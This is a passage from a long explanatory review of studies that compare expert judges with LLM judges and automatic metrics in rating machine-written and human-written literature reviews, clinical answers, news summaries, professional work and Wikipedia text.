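Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the machine's literature reviews higher at both conferences, while GPT-5 rated the two nearly equally. The only clear reversal is therefore Gemini's for CVPR, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote PaperOrchestra's papers. PaperOrchestra had a further advantage because it revised each draft using an automated reviewer's comments and restored the previous version if the reviewer's score fell.

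The reversal did not extend to whole papers. Two automated review systems also decided whether to accept each paper, and both accepted more of the human ones. Of the CVPR papers, one system accepted 71% of the human papers and 48% of PaperOrchestra's. The other, which could search the literature, accepted 86% of the human papers and 84% of PaperOrchestra's.

The judges' verdicts also correlated less with the researchers' on literature reviews than on overall quality. In side-by-side comparisons of overall quality, the correlation was 0.65 for GPT-5 and 0.57 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For literature reviews, it was 0.28 and 0.09. Yet the two judges' verdicts on literature reviews correlated with each other at 0.57, so the judges, as in LitReview Arena, shared a preference that the experts did not have.

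Song and colleagues read the cases to identify that preference and concluded that the judges rewarded rigid structure, such as paragraphs that go explicitly from problem to gap to solution, or bulleted groups of related work. The researchers preferred dense, practical facts in a connected narrative, which the judges often marked down for lacking visible signposts. This fits the formatting experiments described earlier, but it is the system developers' interpretation, not the result of a controlled test.

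The human evaluation has weaknesses too. If the 180 evaluations were spread evenly over the three opponents, only about 60 compared PaperOrchestra with a human paper. Blinding was imperfect because some manuscripts carried conference headers, signs of earlier publication or authors' names. Reviewers were instructed to ignore these, but seeing a conference header may still have made them more likely to prefer the human paper.

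### Surveys ranked by doctoral researchers

LongJudgeBench (Chen et al., June 2026) compares the verdicts of eight LLM judge configurations with human verdicts. Each judge was tested with up to four prompts, which differed in whether they included a rubric and a reference text. On average across the 32 combinations of judge and prompt, the judges matched human verdicts 56.4% of the time. Most of the texts were machine-written, and only one of the six datasets, SurGE, includes human articles.

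SurGE has 41 computer science topics, each with one human-written survey and three machine-written ones. For each topic, two doctoral researchers with peer-review experience ranked the four anonymous surveys, once for structure and once for content. When given a plain prompt to judge content, DeepSeek-V4-Flash ordered 78% of the pairs as the researchers did, Qwen3-Max 72% and GPT-5.2 33%. GPT-5.2's agreement fell to between 20% and 23% when it was given a rubric, a reference or both.

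GPT-5.2 did worse than chance, since guessing would give about 50%. Ties and failed responses counted as errors, but they cannot fully explain this, because GPT-5.2 also tended to rank the surveys in the opposite order from the researchers, with correlations of −0.07 to −0.40.

Chen and colleagues do not report where the judges placed the human survey, so this may not be a reversal between human and machine text. Four surveys make six pairs, three of which include the human one. A judge that got those three wrong and the other three right would score 50%. GPT-5.2 scored lower, so it must also have disagreed with the researchers on some pairs of machine surveys. Its problem was therefore broader than Qwen3-235B's in LitReview Arena.

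Accuracy depended on the prompt as well as the model. Giving GPT-5.2 a rubric raised its accuracy on structure from 42% to 72% but lowered its accuracy on content from 33% to 20%. In another dataset, Chen and colleagues swapped the order of the texts in each pair of machine-written medical reviews. After the swap, GPT-5.2 contradicted its first verdict on 55.6% of the pairs, and Kimi-K2.6 on 23.3%. An evaluator who has validated one model with one prompt cannot assume that the result holds for a different model or prompt.

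In one of the benchmark's cases, the LLM judge missed an error that a specialist would notice. A user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, a way of sending data that Anthropic had recently released. The machine's answer was about 14,000 tokens long and mostly described a different streaming method from another Anthropic product. The judge, Qwen3-Max, treated the two methods as the same and gave the answer 8.85, while the human graders gave it 5.37.

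### The same pattern in translated novels

Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, found a similar disagreement in fiction. Fifteen keen readers, who were not translation experts, compared published English translations of 15 recent novels with machine versions. They preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 judgements of short passages, although they could not reliably tell which version was which. All three automatic metrics, including an LLM judge, scored the machine versions higher. The machine pipeline had used a modified version of that judge to review its drafts, which may have inflated the judge's scores but would not explain the other two metrics' results.

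## Blind comparisons by experts, and why their results differ

Experts who don't know whether a person or a machine wrote a text do not always prefer the human version. They favoured the human drafts in LitReview Arena, but in a study published in *Nature* in February 2026, scientists preferred one system's answers to those of PhD students and postdocs 70% of the time. The studies used different machines, human writers and procedures, any of which could have affected the results.

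### Ten headache specialists

In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) asked ten academic specialists in the United States and Canada to answer one clinical question each, in 200 to 300 words with references. The specialists averaged 21.9 years of medical experience, and each had published at least three review articles. They could not use language models and knew that colleagues would judge their answers.

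Anthropic's Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 answered the same questions. Each model ran in a pipeline that searched PubMed (a database of medical papers), selected relevant abstracts, summarised them and combined the summaries into an answer. The machine answers date from early 2025.

Each specialist then reviewed five questions that other specialists had answered. Each question had four anonymous answers, making 200 assessments in total. Reviewers scored correctness, completeness and conciseness by starting at 10 and taking off a point for every flaw. They also rated usefulness from 1 to 10, chose a favourite and guessed which answer a person had written.

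| Measure | Specialists | Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | p-value, specialists against Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 | 0.947 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 | 0.130 |
| Conciseness | 9.52 | 9.52 | 8.76 | 8.48 | 1.0 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 | 0.057 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference. None of the gaps with Sonnet is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Yet reviewers chose the specialist's answer as their favourite in 26 of 50 cases, compared with the 12 or 13 expected if all four answers were equally good.

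Scoring answers by counting flaws helps explain why the scores look so much closer than the preferences. A 250-word answer has room for only a few flaws, so good answers all score near 10, and their strengths earn no credit. The gap was widest on usefulness, the only measure based on an overall judgement.

The significance test also treated the two sets of 50 scores as unrelated, although the same reviewer had scored both answers each time. A paired test would have cancelled out differences in strictness between reviewers and might have detected a smaller gap. However, the 50 scores cover only ten specialist answers, so they provide less independent evidence than scores of 50 different answers would.

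The reviewers' written comments mention several qualities that the rubric left out:

- **Synthesis:** the writer interprets the findings for a clinician instead of listing what each paper reported.
- **Clinical order:** the answer follows the steps by which a doctor would assess and treat a patient.
- **Authoritative sources:** the references include the landmark trials and the official diagnostic criteria. The rubric penalised missing key references but did not ask how good the cited ones were.
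- **Practical detail:** the answer gives doses and contraindications and anticipates questions that would come up in a clinic.
- **Judgement:** the writer says when the evidence is too thin for a conclusion, or gives advice from experience.

An automatic citation check could reverse some of these judgements. It would count expert opinions without a reference as unsupported, although reviewers valued them. It would also pass doses that the machines had copied correctly from trials, which reviewers objected to because doctors do not use them in practice.

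Some of the machines' weaknesses may have arisen because the pipeline used only abstracts. Reviewers praised answers that used information from the body of a paper.

The blinding was only partly successful. Reviewers identified the specialist's answer 64% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Typing errors suggested a human writer, while the label "systematic review" on a short answer suggested a machine. Recognising a colleague's work may have made reviewers like it more, but one reviewer who identified the specialist's answer still thought that GPT-4o's was perhaps more useful, because it gave dosing ranges.

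### OpenScholar and answers written in an hour

In *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024), experts preferred the system's answers to those written by other experts. The system, also called OpenScholar, searches a collection of 45 million open-access papers, drafts an answer, criticises the draft, searches again if something is missing and then checks the citations. Asai and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o and with a much smaller 8-billion-parameter model they had trained for the task. They also tested GPT-4o alone, without a literature search.

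Twelve PhD students and postdocs wrote the human answers to 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine. They could use search engines but not language models, and spent an average of 56 minutes on each question and answer. Sixteen experts, including the 12 writers, then compared human and machine answers in their own fields. Nobody judged answers to a question they had written.

| System | Reviewers preferred the machine | Tie | Reviewers preferred the human |
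|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |
| OpenScholar, 8-billion-parameter model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |

The University of Washington, where much of the team worked, reported the same rounded preference rates when the study appeared in *Nature*. The smaller model won 51% of all comparisons and 58% of those that did not end in a tie.

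The two GPT-4o results are the most informative because both used the same questions and human answers. GPT-4o lost most comparisons when it answered from memory and won most when it could search the literature and revise its answers. A general preference for machine prose among the experts would not explain that change.

Reviewers seem to have cared most about coverage. On five-point scales, the smaller model scored 0.3 points below the human writers for organisation and 0.4 below for relevance, but 0.7 above for coverage, and reviewers still preferred its articles more often than the human-written ones.

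Good coverage is easier in a longer answer. In the 2024 preprint, OpenScholar's answers were 2.4 times as long as the human ones with GPT-4o and 2.0 times as long with the smaller model. The figures from the *Nature* version differ. The two systems averaged 1,447 and 706 words, against 424 for the human writers, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'* (2026).

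To test whether length explained the result, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten its OpenScholar answers to about 333 words for 50 randomly chosen questions. Reviewers preferred the shortened answer or called a tie on 75% of the questions, almost the same as the 76.8% for the full-length answers, so length alone probably does not explain the machine's lead.

The rerun leaves some doubt about the size of that lead. With 50 questions, the 75% figure has a margin of error of about 12 points, and it combines wins and ties. If ties had risen from 7% to 25%, the shortened answers would have won only half the comparisons outright. The shortened answers also kept some benefits of the longer draft, since GPT-4o could pick the best material from it, while the human writers had to find and write everything in about an hour.

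The reviewers spent an average of five minutes on each comparison. A 424-word answer and one 2.4 times as long come to about 1,440 words, which takes six minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Some pairs were shorter, but few reviewers can have had time to open the cited papers. They could judge how much an answer covered far more easily than whether it was correct.

### GDPval: the same tasks, newer models

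OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on professional work from 44 occupations, including nursing, law, editing and journalism. Much of the work consists of spreadsheets, slides and formatted documents, so the results apply only indirectly to encyclopedia articles or literature reviews. But unlike the other two studies, GDPval has compared several generations of models with the same human work.

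Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based each task on their own work and supplied the finished product. They estimated that the 220 public tasks took an average of 404 minutes each, and other professionals checked these estimates. Graders from the same occupation then saw the request, any reference files and the unlabelled human and machine versions. Each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, giving almost 2,000 comparisons per model.

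Comparisons took over an hour on average. Although they were blind, graders had clues to authorship, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

OpenAI's models improved quickly. GPT-4o beat the professional's version 12.5% of the time, o4-mini 29.1%, o3 35.2% and GPT-5 39.0%. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 paper, won or tied 47.6% of the time. On a poster for ICLR 2026, Patwardhan and colleagues (2026) reported that several newer models had passed 50% and the top one had reached about 74%, again counting ties.

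Counting ties as successes makes a model look better, but only wins show how often its work was better. In the OpenScholar study, reviewers preferred the human answer to that of GPT-4o alone in 54% of comparisons, so the model would have scored 46% with ties counted as successes. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, GDPval's public leaderboard reports both wins alone and wins plus ties.

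Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing entries, they most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic".

#### Much lower win rates for plain text

The models did far worse when the output was plain text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of those comparisons and GPT-5 won 22%. Claude won 46% of the comparisons for PDFs, 45% for Excel files and 48% for PowerPoint presentations.

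The Decoder suggests that attractive layout influences graders and that plain text removes this advantage. That is conjecture, and Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations. A model might do badly on them because the work is harder. Plain text also made up less than a fifth of the deliverables, so its win rates are based on relatively few tasks.

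Comparing the two models avoids part of this problem, because both did the same tasks. GPT-5 led Claude by 8 points on plain text but trailed it by 9 on Excel files, where it won 36%. Differences in task difficulty cannot easily explain why the order changed. Claude's skill with files and layout is a more likely reason, but it doesn't explain why both models did so badly on plain text.

Patwardhan and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of layout when they told GPT-5 to convert its files to images and check them for visual errors before submitting. Serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. They also told it to check its work for accuracy and avoid wordiness, so better formatting may account for only part of the gain.

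The 2026 poster does not break its results down by file type, so the rise to 74% does not show whether newer models have also caught up on plain text, the format closest to an article.

### Later leaderboards use model judges

GDPval-AA, the best-known successor to GDPval, uses language models instead of human graders. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs it, giving models the same 220 tasks and calculating Elo ratings from blind pairwise comparisons. The first version used one language model as the judge. The version released in June 2026 uses a rotating panel of three, according to *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki page on systems-analysis.ru.

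That version also set the work of human experts at about 1,000 points, so a higher rating meant that the model judges, on balance, preferred a model's work to the experts'. The current version instead anchors its scale to one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets at 1,600 points. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* shows Claude Opus 5.5 in first place with 1,866 points and no humans among the top 15 entries.

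The experts' score of 1,000 and Claude's 1,866 are on different scales, so they cannot be used to compare Claude with professionals. Even on a single scale, the scores would reflect the preferences of model judges, not experts. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, based on GPT-5, agreed less with human experts when it judged work by OpenAI's stronger models. The ICLR poster's 74% is therefore better evidence of what experts prefer, even though the models on GDPval-AA are newer.

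### How the three studies differed

| | Headache specialists | OpenScholar | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | Ten specialists, average 21.9 years' experience | 12 PhD students and postdocs | Professionals, average 14 years' experience |
| Purpose of the human text | Written for the study, for colleagues to judge | Written for the benchmark | Based on the writer's own professional work |
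| Time spent on it | Not reported | 56 minutes | 404 minutes |
| Length of the human text | 200–300 words | 424 words on average | Varies, often files |
| Time per judgement | At least 36 minutes per answer | About 5 minutes per pair | Over an hour per comparison |
| Leading machine | Sonnet, early 2025 | OpenScholar with GPT-4o, 2024 | Claude Opus 4.1, 2025; a newer model, 2026 |
| Question to reviewers | Which of four answers do you prefer? | Which of two answers is better, or is it a tie? | Which version better meets the work request? |
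| Result | Specialist's answer preferred in 52% of cases | Machine preferred 70%, tied 7% | Machine won or tied 47.6% in 2025, about 74% in 2026 |

The 36 minutes comes from dividing the 120 hours that Lozano and colleagues report by 200 assessments. They told reviewers to expect about five hours' work each, but the reported total averages more than twelve hours per reviewer.

The percentages in the last row measure different things. The headache specialists' 52% comes from a comparison with three alternatives at once, while OpenScholar's 70% comes from a comparison with one. GDPval's figures include ties as successes.

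### Explanations with some evidence

**Newer models do better.** GDPval shows this most clearly, because OpenAI's win rate tripled between GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the same tasks and against the same human work. Results from 2024 models are therefore a poor guide to what current systems can do. But the age of the model doesn't explain why the headache and OpenScholar studies disagree, because both tested GPT-4o with access to scientific literature. The headache specialists scored significantly higher than GPT-4o on all four measures, while OpenScholar's version of GPT-4o easily beat the PhD students and postdocs.

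**The software around a model affects its results.** OpenScholar raised GPT-4o's win rate from 32% to 70%. The headache pipeline also searched for papers, but it relied on abstracts, while OpenScholar could draw on full texts and revise its drafts. Better software may account for some of the difference between the studies. To find out how much, someone would have to run both systems on the same questions.

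**Detailed instructions help the machine.** A GDPval prompt normally tells the model what to produce and what to base it on. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. LitReview Arena gave its systems a one-line instruction, so they had to decide what the review should cover. The short instruction may have contributed to their losses, but nobody has tested LitReview Arena with fuller ones.

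The shortened OpenScholar answers did almost as well as the full ones, so the word limit in the headache study is unlikely to be the main reason the specialists won. However, the rerun covered only one system and one target length, and it does not show what would happen with articles of several thousand words.

### Explanations that remain conjecture

One obvious possible explanation is the effort that went into the human text. An expert can answer a research question competently in an hour, but can't read a field closely or fully develop an argument in that time. LitReview Arena fits this explanation, because its human drafts, which may have been published surveys, beat GPT-5.2, a much newer model than GPT-4o. In GDPval, models' win rates were highest on tasks that took professionals less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. But longer tasks differ in other ways too, and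 none of the three studies compared a quick and a careful answer by the same expert.

The writers' skill matters as much as their time, and the writers described as "expert" vary widely between studies. *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews* compared ten AI writing tools with four surgeons in training, none of them a native English speaker. Only two had written scientific text before, in each case a doctoral thesis. Outscoring them would not have shown that a tool could match an experienced reviewer. In *Comparative Analysis of Six Large Language Models' Generative Ability*, experts wrote the comparison texts on eye medicine, and all six AI tools scored lower than the experts in every category, except that OpenEvidence did not score lower on literature support.

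The time reviewers spend might also affect who wins. A quick reader notices breadth, clear organisation and fluent prose, all of which current models produce easily. A reader with an hour can look up a reference or notice that a recommended dose is wrong. This would help explain why the five-minute reviews favoured the machine and the longer headache reviews favoured the specialists. But longer reviews do not always favour the experts. GDPval's graders spent over an hour on each comparison, and by 2026 they judged the best model's work at least as good as the professionals' about 74% of the time.

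An experiment could separate the effect of experts' effort from that of reviewers' reading time. Experts would answer each question twice, once in an hour and once over several days. Reviewers would be randomly given either five minutes or an hour to compare each answer with the machine's. If effort is the main factor, the human win rate should be higher for the slower answers under both time limits. If reading time is the main factor, the win rate should be higher in the hour-long reviews, even for answers written in an hour.

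Reviewers in different fields may also want different things from a text. A scientist looking for an overview may value an answer that mentions more papers, while a doctor deciding on treatment may prefer a shorter one that cites the right trial and gives a usable dose. The studies also differ in other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate this effect.

The purpose of the text could matter in the same way. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* described a study in which both GPT-5.5 and former journal editors preferred Claude's feedback on research papers to reports from paid experts. Feedback can be useful if it finds many possible problems, because the author can ignore the weak suggestions, but readers of a published article would have to work out for themselves which points to ignore.

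## Editors' verdicts in newsrooms and on Wikipedia

Journalists, press officers and Wikipedia editors routinely decide whether factual text is fit to publish, and they deal with the consequences when it is wrong. Several organisations have asked such people to judge generated text by their usual standards. Most of these organisations wanted to know whether the text was usable, so few also had them grade human-written text under the same conditions.

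### Answers about the news

The largest of these projects is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from real audience searches, such as how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, and the organisers did not choose them for difficulty. Each prompt included a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

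A total of 271 journalists then graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. They looked for problems of five kinds:

- **Accuracy:** wrong facts or altered quotations.
- **Sourcing:** claims that the cited source does not support, or no source at all.
- **Opinion and fact:** someone's view presented as established.
- **Editorialising:** a judgement attributed to the broadcaster that its article does not contain.
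- **Context:** too little background for a non-expert to understand the answer.

A factual error counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%.

The table shows the share of each assistant's answers that had a significant issue. The last three columns are calculated from the report's published counts. The column for facts excludes altered quotations, which the journalists graded separately.

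| Assistant | Any significant issue | Facts | Sourcing | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 14% | 72% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 18% | 15% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 20% | 24% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 16% | 15% | 10% |

Gemini accounts for much of the overall share of answers with a significant issue, which would be about 34% without it. It ranks last on that measure, yet it had the fewest answers with seriously wrong facts. Choosing an assistant by the overall figures would mostly mean choosing by the quality of its citations.

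The results also varied by question. Excluding sourcing issues, the journalists found significant issues in 48% of the answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of those on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories and on questions that required them to separate fact from opinion.

A journalist can notice problems that an automatic citation checker may miss. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini based much of its answer on a Radio France comedy segment and repeated a crude joke as if it were reporting. It linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of this material. An automatic check could have caught the wrong link, and perhaps the words Gemini had added to a quotation from the segment. If the link and quotation had been correct, the same check might well have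 passed the answer. Someone had to recognise the programme as satire to see that it was unsuitable as a source.

Journalists had to describe every significant issue they recorded, and a project team at each broadcaster checked that the evidence supported it. The published method mentions no similar check on answers that the journalists had passed, so any errors they missed probably went unrecorded.

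The journalists also knew that every answer came from a machine. Their employers have a stake in the result, since the same report calls for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work. The errors are still real, but this could have affected which issues the journalists rated as significant rather than minor.

The study graded no human-written answers, so its 45% is hard to compare with human performance. A broadcaster's own articles, graded on the same form, would presumably have had fewer wrong facts. But the sourcing question counted the lack of any direct source as a significant issue, so a news article with no links might have failed on sourcing alone.

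The figures also do not describe current products, since ChatGPT's free version then ran on GPT-4o and Gemini's on 2.5 Flash. The BBC had run an earlier round alone, and the share of answers with significant issues in its own evaluations fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The EBU and BBC describe this as an improvement in the assistants, but also note that the second round's questions had to be fixed further in advance. That round therefore probably included fewer developing stories, which assistants handle worst, and some of the 14-point drop may come from easier questions. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 results the following summer.

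*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (July 2026) examined 41,331 news-article summaries generated by Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser. A language model split each summary into sentences and checked each one against the original article. It found 82.8% of the sentences fully supported, and the paper concludes that such summaries are more accurate than earlier manual audits had suggested.

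The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one is a share of sentences and the other is a share of whole answers. If a summary has five sentences and each independently has an 82.8% chance of being supported, 61% of summaries would contain at least one unsupported sentence. The true share is probably lower, since errors tend to cluster, and a journalist would consider many of the errors too small to be significant. The browsers also had an easier task, because they summarised an article already on the screen, while the assistants had to find their own sources. The model judge therefore didn't have to assess whether the article was a suitable source.

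### Press summaries at *Science*

The press team of the journal *Science* had human-written text to compare with ChatGPT's. Its writers send reporters a weekly newsletter with about five briefs on forthcoming papers, each 250 to 350 words long, team member Abigail Eisenstadt said on the podcast Grammar Girl. In December 2023 the team began a year-long trial, led by Eisenstadt, of ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of ChatGPT.

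*Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?* (Eisenstadt, 2025) describes a test in which a press-package team had ChatGPT Plus summarise papers the team had already covered. Each paper was summarised in response to three prompts: one asked in general terms what the study was about, another asked for something more abstract but still accessible to journalists, and the third followed the team's own template. The writer of the published brief on each paper then compared the summaries with that brief. The writer rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it would be to include each summary in the press package and how compelling it was, and explained any objections. Eisenstadt concluded that ChatGPT Plus did not meet the team's standards.

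The most instructive mistake was one of the machine's headlines for a paper on body weight and psychiatric disorders: "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds." The paper had found a correlation between higher body mass index in childhood and the risk of schizophrenia, which disappeared in adulthood. Replacing "increases" with "linked to" would remove the causal claim, so a metric that counts shared words would barely register the error. The error is serious for a press office because reporters may repeat the claim to the public. The confusion of correlation with causation came up several times, according to The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases* (2025), an interview with Eisenstadt.

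ChatGPT Plus also did poorly when a brief had to cover two papers together. A writer would look for a theme connecting the papers, but the machine wrote about only one. It did much better on review articles and perspectives. According to Eisenstadt, this is because those pieces already interpret the research for a wider audience, so the machine only has to condense the interpretation. At a 2024 conference session reported by NASW, the US National Association of Science Writers, her colleague summed up the interim findings in her words: "It can summarize and it can't synthesize." The headache specialists made a similar criticism of machine answers that listed findings without interpreting them.

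Every grader in this trial knew which text was the machine's and was comparing it with one they had written themselves. A writer may prefer their own phrasing and emphasis, and may not welcome the idea of software doing their job. Eisenstadt said the results made her feel very secure in her job. She said the trial was designed this way because the extra reading was already a burden on busy writers, and because only someone who knew the paper would notice that a summary had left out the sample size or the fact that the subjects were mice.

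The second reason supports choosing reviewers who know the paper, but they don't have to judge their own work. Another member of the team could have read the paper and then graded the brief and the machine's summaries without labels. That would have taken more time, and on a small team the reviewer might have recognised a colleague's style or remembered the published brief.

The writers also considered how much work it would take to make the text safe to publish, which no score for the text itself includes. An editor would have had to read the whole study, including the methods, to catch the problem with the schizophrenia headline. Eisenstadt doubted that even the better summaries would save time once someone had checked them. A summary with one hidden error may therefore be less useful to an editor than one with several obvious errors, even if it gets a higher accuracy score.

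These findings are from ChatGPT as it was in 2023 and 2024, and the team chose its prompts when little was known about how to write them. In November 2025 Eisenstadt had no plans to repeat the trial, but she thought a future version should be shorter and more intensive because models change quickly.

### How rarely researchers ask Wikipedia's editors

Wikipedia's volunteer editors decide which text stays on the site. Reeves and Simperl (2025) report in *Machines in the Margins* that Wikipedia's policy at the time strongly discouraged using language models to write article content. Generated text also risks breaking the site's other rules. Articles must be accurate and cite trustworthy external sources, which excludes Wikipedia itself. Language models can produce fluent text with no source behind it, and editors have removed sentences that some earlier systems copied from copyrighted pages.

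Wikipedia editors accept some automation. Bots make up to 16.5% of the edits on English Wikipedia, mostly to correct mistakes and do routine administration. In interviews that Reeves and Simperl cite, editors said they would accept machine-learning tools if people kept overall control and could see how the tools reached their results. Automated articles are far more common in some languages than in others. Programs generated more than half of the articles in the Vietnamese and Serbo-Croatian editions, and a single user generated over a million articles of disputed quality in the Egyptian Arabic edition.

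Researchers who build systems to write Wikipedia content have seldom asked editors what they think of it. Reeves and Simperl searched five databases for peer-reviewed work published since 2014 and found 51 studies in which researchers built and tested such a system. Of these, 44 used computational measures, mainly word overlap with a source or reference text. Ten used evaluators recruited without regard to Wikipedia experience, usually students or crowd workers. In seven, the researchers put generated content on Wikipedia and tracked what happened to it. In four, they asked experienced or active editors to evaluate the content.

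These groups add up to more than 51 because some studies used several methods, so the 44 did not all rely on computation alone, though Reeves and Simperl say that most of the 51 did. Three of the four studies came from one line of work by Kaffee and colleagues, who tested short summaries, so they offer less variety than four independent studies would. The fourth, by Piccardi and colleagues, tested suggestions for article sections. None of the four produced a verdict on a full-length article, whereas STORM's ten editors were asked to read full-length articles.

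Piccardi and colleagues also showed their suggestions to crowd workers, whose judgements differed significantly from the editors'. Both groups considered whether a suggestion was linguistically suitable, but the editors also had their own views about which sections an article should have. A heading such as "Personal life" might be clear but wrong for a particular page. The finding concerns headings, so it doesn't show how far the two groups would differ over prose, but it does suggest that crowd workers' approval is weak evidence that editors would accept the same output.

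Putting text on the live site seems to offer the most realistic test, because editors treat it like any other contribution. In one early project, Banerjee and Mitra published a generated article and used the edits and comments to improve their next two systems. Editors who delete an article have clearly rejected it, but an article that survives unchanged may have satisfied them or gone unread. Reeves and Simperl found no formal method in these studies for evaluating the edits. A researcher could add one by recording how many experienced editors visited the page and by publishing human-written articles on equally obscure subjects for comparison, with the community's permission.

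### Descartes and the editors who used it

A pilot in Wikipedia's Android app measured acceptance more directly, although on much shorter text. The pilot used Descartes, a language model released in 2022 that writes the short description shown under an article's title, such as "Territory of Canada" for Yukon. Over a month and a half, 375 editors had access to its suggestions for 3,968 articles (Šakota, Brant and colleagues, 2026, *Integrating Machine-Generated Short Descriptions into the Wikipedia Android App*). An editor could reveal two suggestions, then accept one, change it or write something else.

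Editors who had agreed to detailed logging accepted 23.5% of the machine's descriptions unchanged and 14.5% with changes. The other 62.0% count as rejected, but that figure is too high because it includes cases where the editor never opened the suggestions.

Wikipedia volunteers then graded descriptions from 1 to 5. Accepted machine descriptions averaged 4.1 and human ones 4.2. The volunteers also said whether they would rewrite each description or revert it as too poor to be worth fixing.

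| Description | Would revert | Would rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's, accepted by an editor | 2.3% | 25.0% |
| Editor's own, written when a suggestion was available | 5.7% | 38.4% |
| Editor's own, with no suggestion available | 15.0% | 25.8% |

Descartes's descriptions were reverted much less often than those that editors wrote without help. But the volunteers graded only the suggestions that an editor had already accepted, while the human descriptions were not selected this way. If the accepted 38% averaged 4.1 and the rest would have averaged 2.5, the model's true average would be about 3.1. The grades therefore measure the work of Descartes and an editor together, and can't show how well Descartes would write alone.

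The editor's contribution appears to be large. Machine descriptions accepted by people with fewer than 50 previous edits averaged 3.6, compared with 4.4 for those accepted by people with more. Šakota and colleagues conclude that experienced editors are better at choosing which suggestions to use. That is plausible, but part of the gap could come from the subjects of the articles, because only editors with at least 50 edits received suggestions for biographies of living people, as a precaution. Giving both groups the same suggestions would settle the question.

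The results also varied by language. In English, the accepted machine descriptions averaged 4.0 and the human ones 4.5, while in Russian the machine descriptions scored higher, at 4.7 to 4.3. The team recommended enabling the feature for everyone in four languages, including Russian and Spanish, and limiting it to editors with at least 50 edits in six others, including English. It advised against using the feature in Arabic and Gujarati, where the volunteers had graded few descriptions and given them low marks.

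## How reliable expert judgement is

Calling a metric wrong because experts disagree with it assumes that the experts are right. Oliva and colleagues describe human evaluation as the de facto standard for machine-written text, but also find that the human judgements behind existing metrics vary in quality. If experts are unreliable enough, their mistakes could explain some apparent ranking reversals.

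### The case against experts

In *The Alien Space of Science*, a paper about generating research ideas, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) found that experts agreed with each other less often than GPT-5.5 agreed with them. The team had AI agents turn ideas into short research reports and used GPT-5.5 to compare the reports. To check its verdicts, they recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and expertise in computer science or AI. Each person compared one pair of anonymous reports, and five people judged each of the ten pairs. GPT-5.5 matched an individual expert's verdict 68% of the time, while two experts judging the same pair agreed 58% of the time. GPT-5.5 also matched the majority verdict on eight of the ten pairs.

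A simple model assumes that one report in each pair really is better and that each expert independently picks it with probability p. Two experts then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 58% when p is 0.70. At that accuracy, even a perfect judge would match a single expert on only 70% of pairs, because the expert is wrong on the rest. A judge that matches a single expert on 68% of pairs must be right about 95% of the time, and it would match the majority of five experts on about 80% of pairs, as GPT-5.5 did. Under these assumptions, GPT-5.5's verdicts would be nearly perfect even though the experts' are mostly noise.

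Ten pairs are too few to establish that. The 95% interval for the judge's 68% runs from 54% to 80%, so it includes the experts' 58%. The recruits had general expertise in the field, but not necessarily in the subject of the report they read. Machines wrote every report, so the study doesn't show how GPT-5.5 would judge an expert's text.

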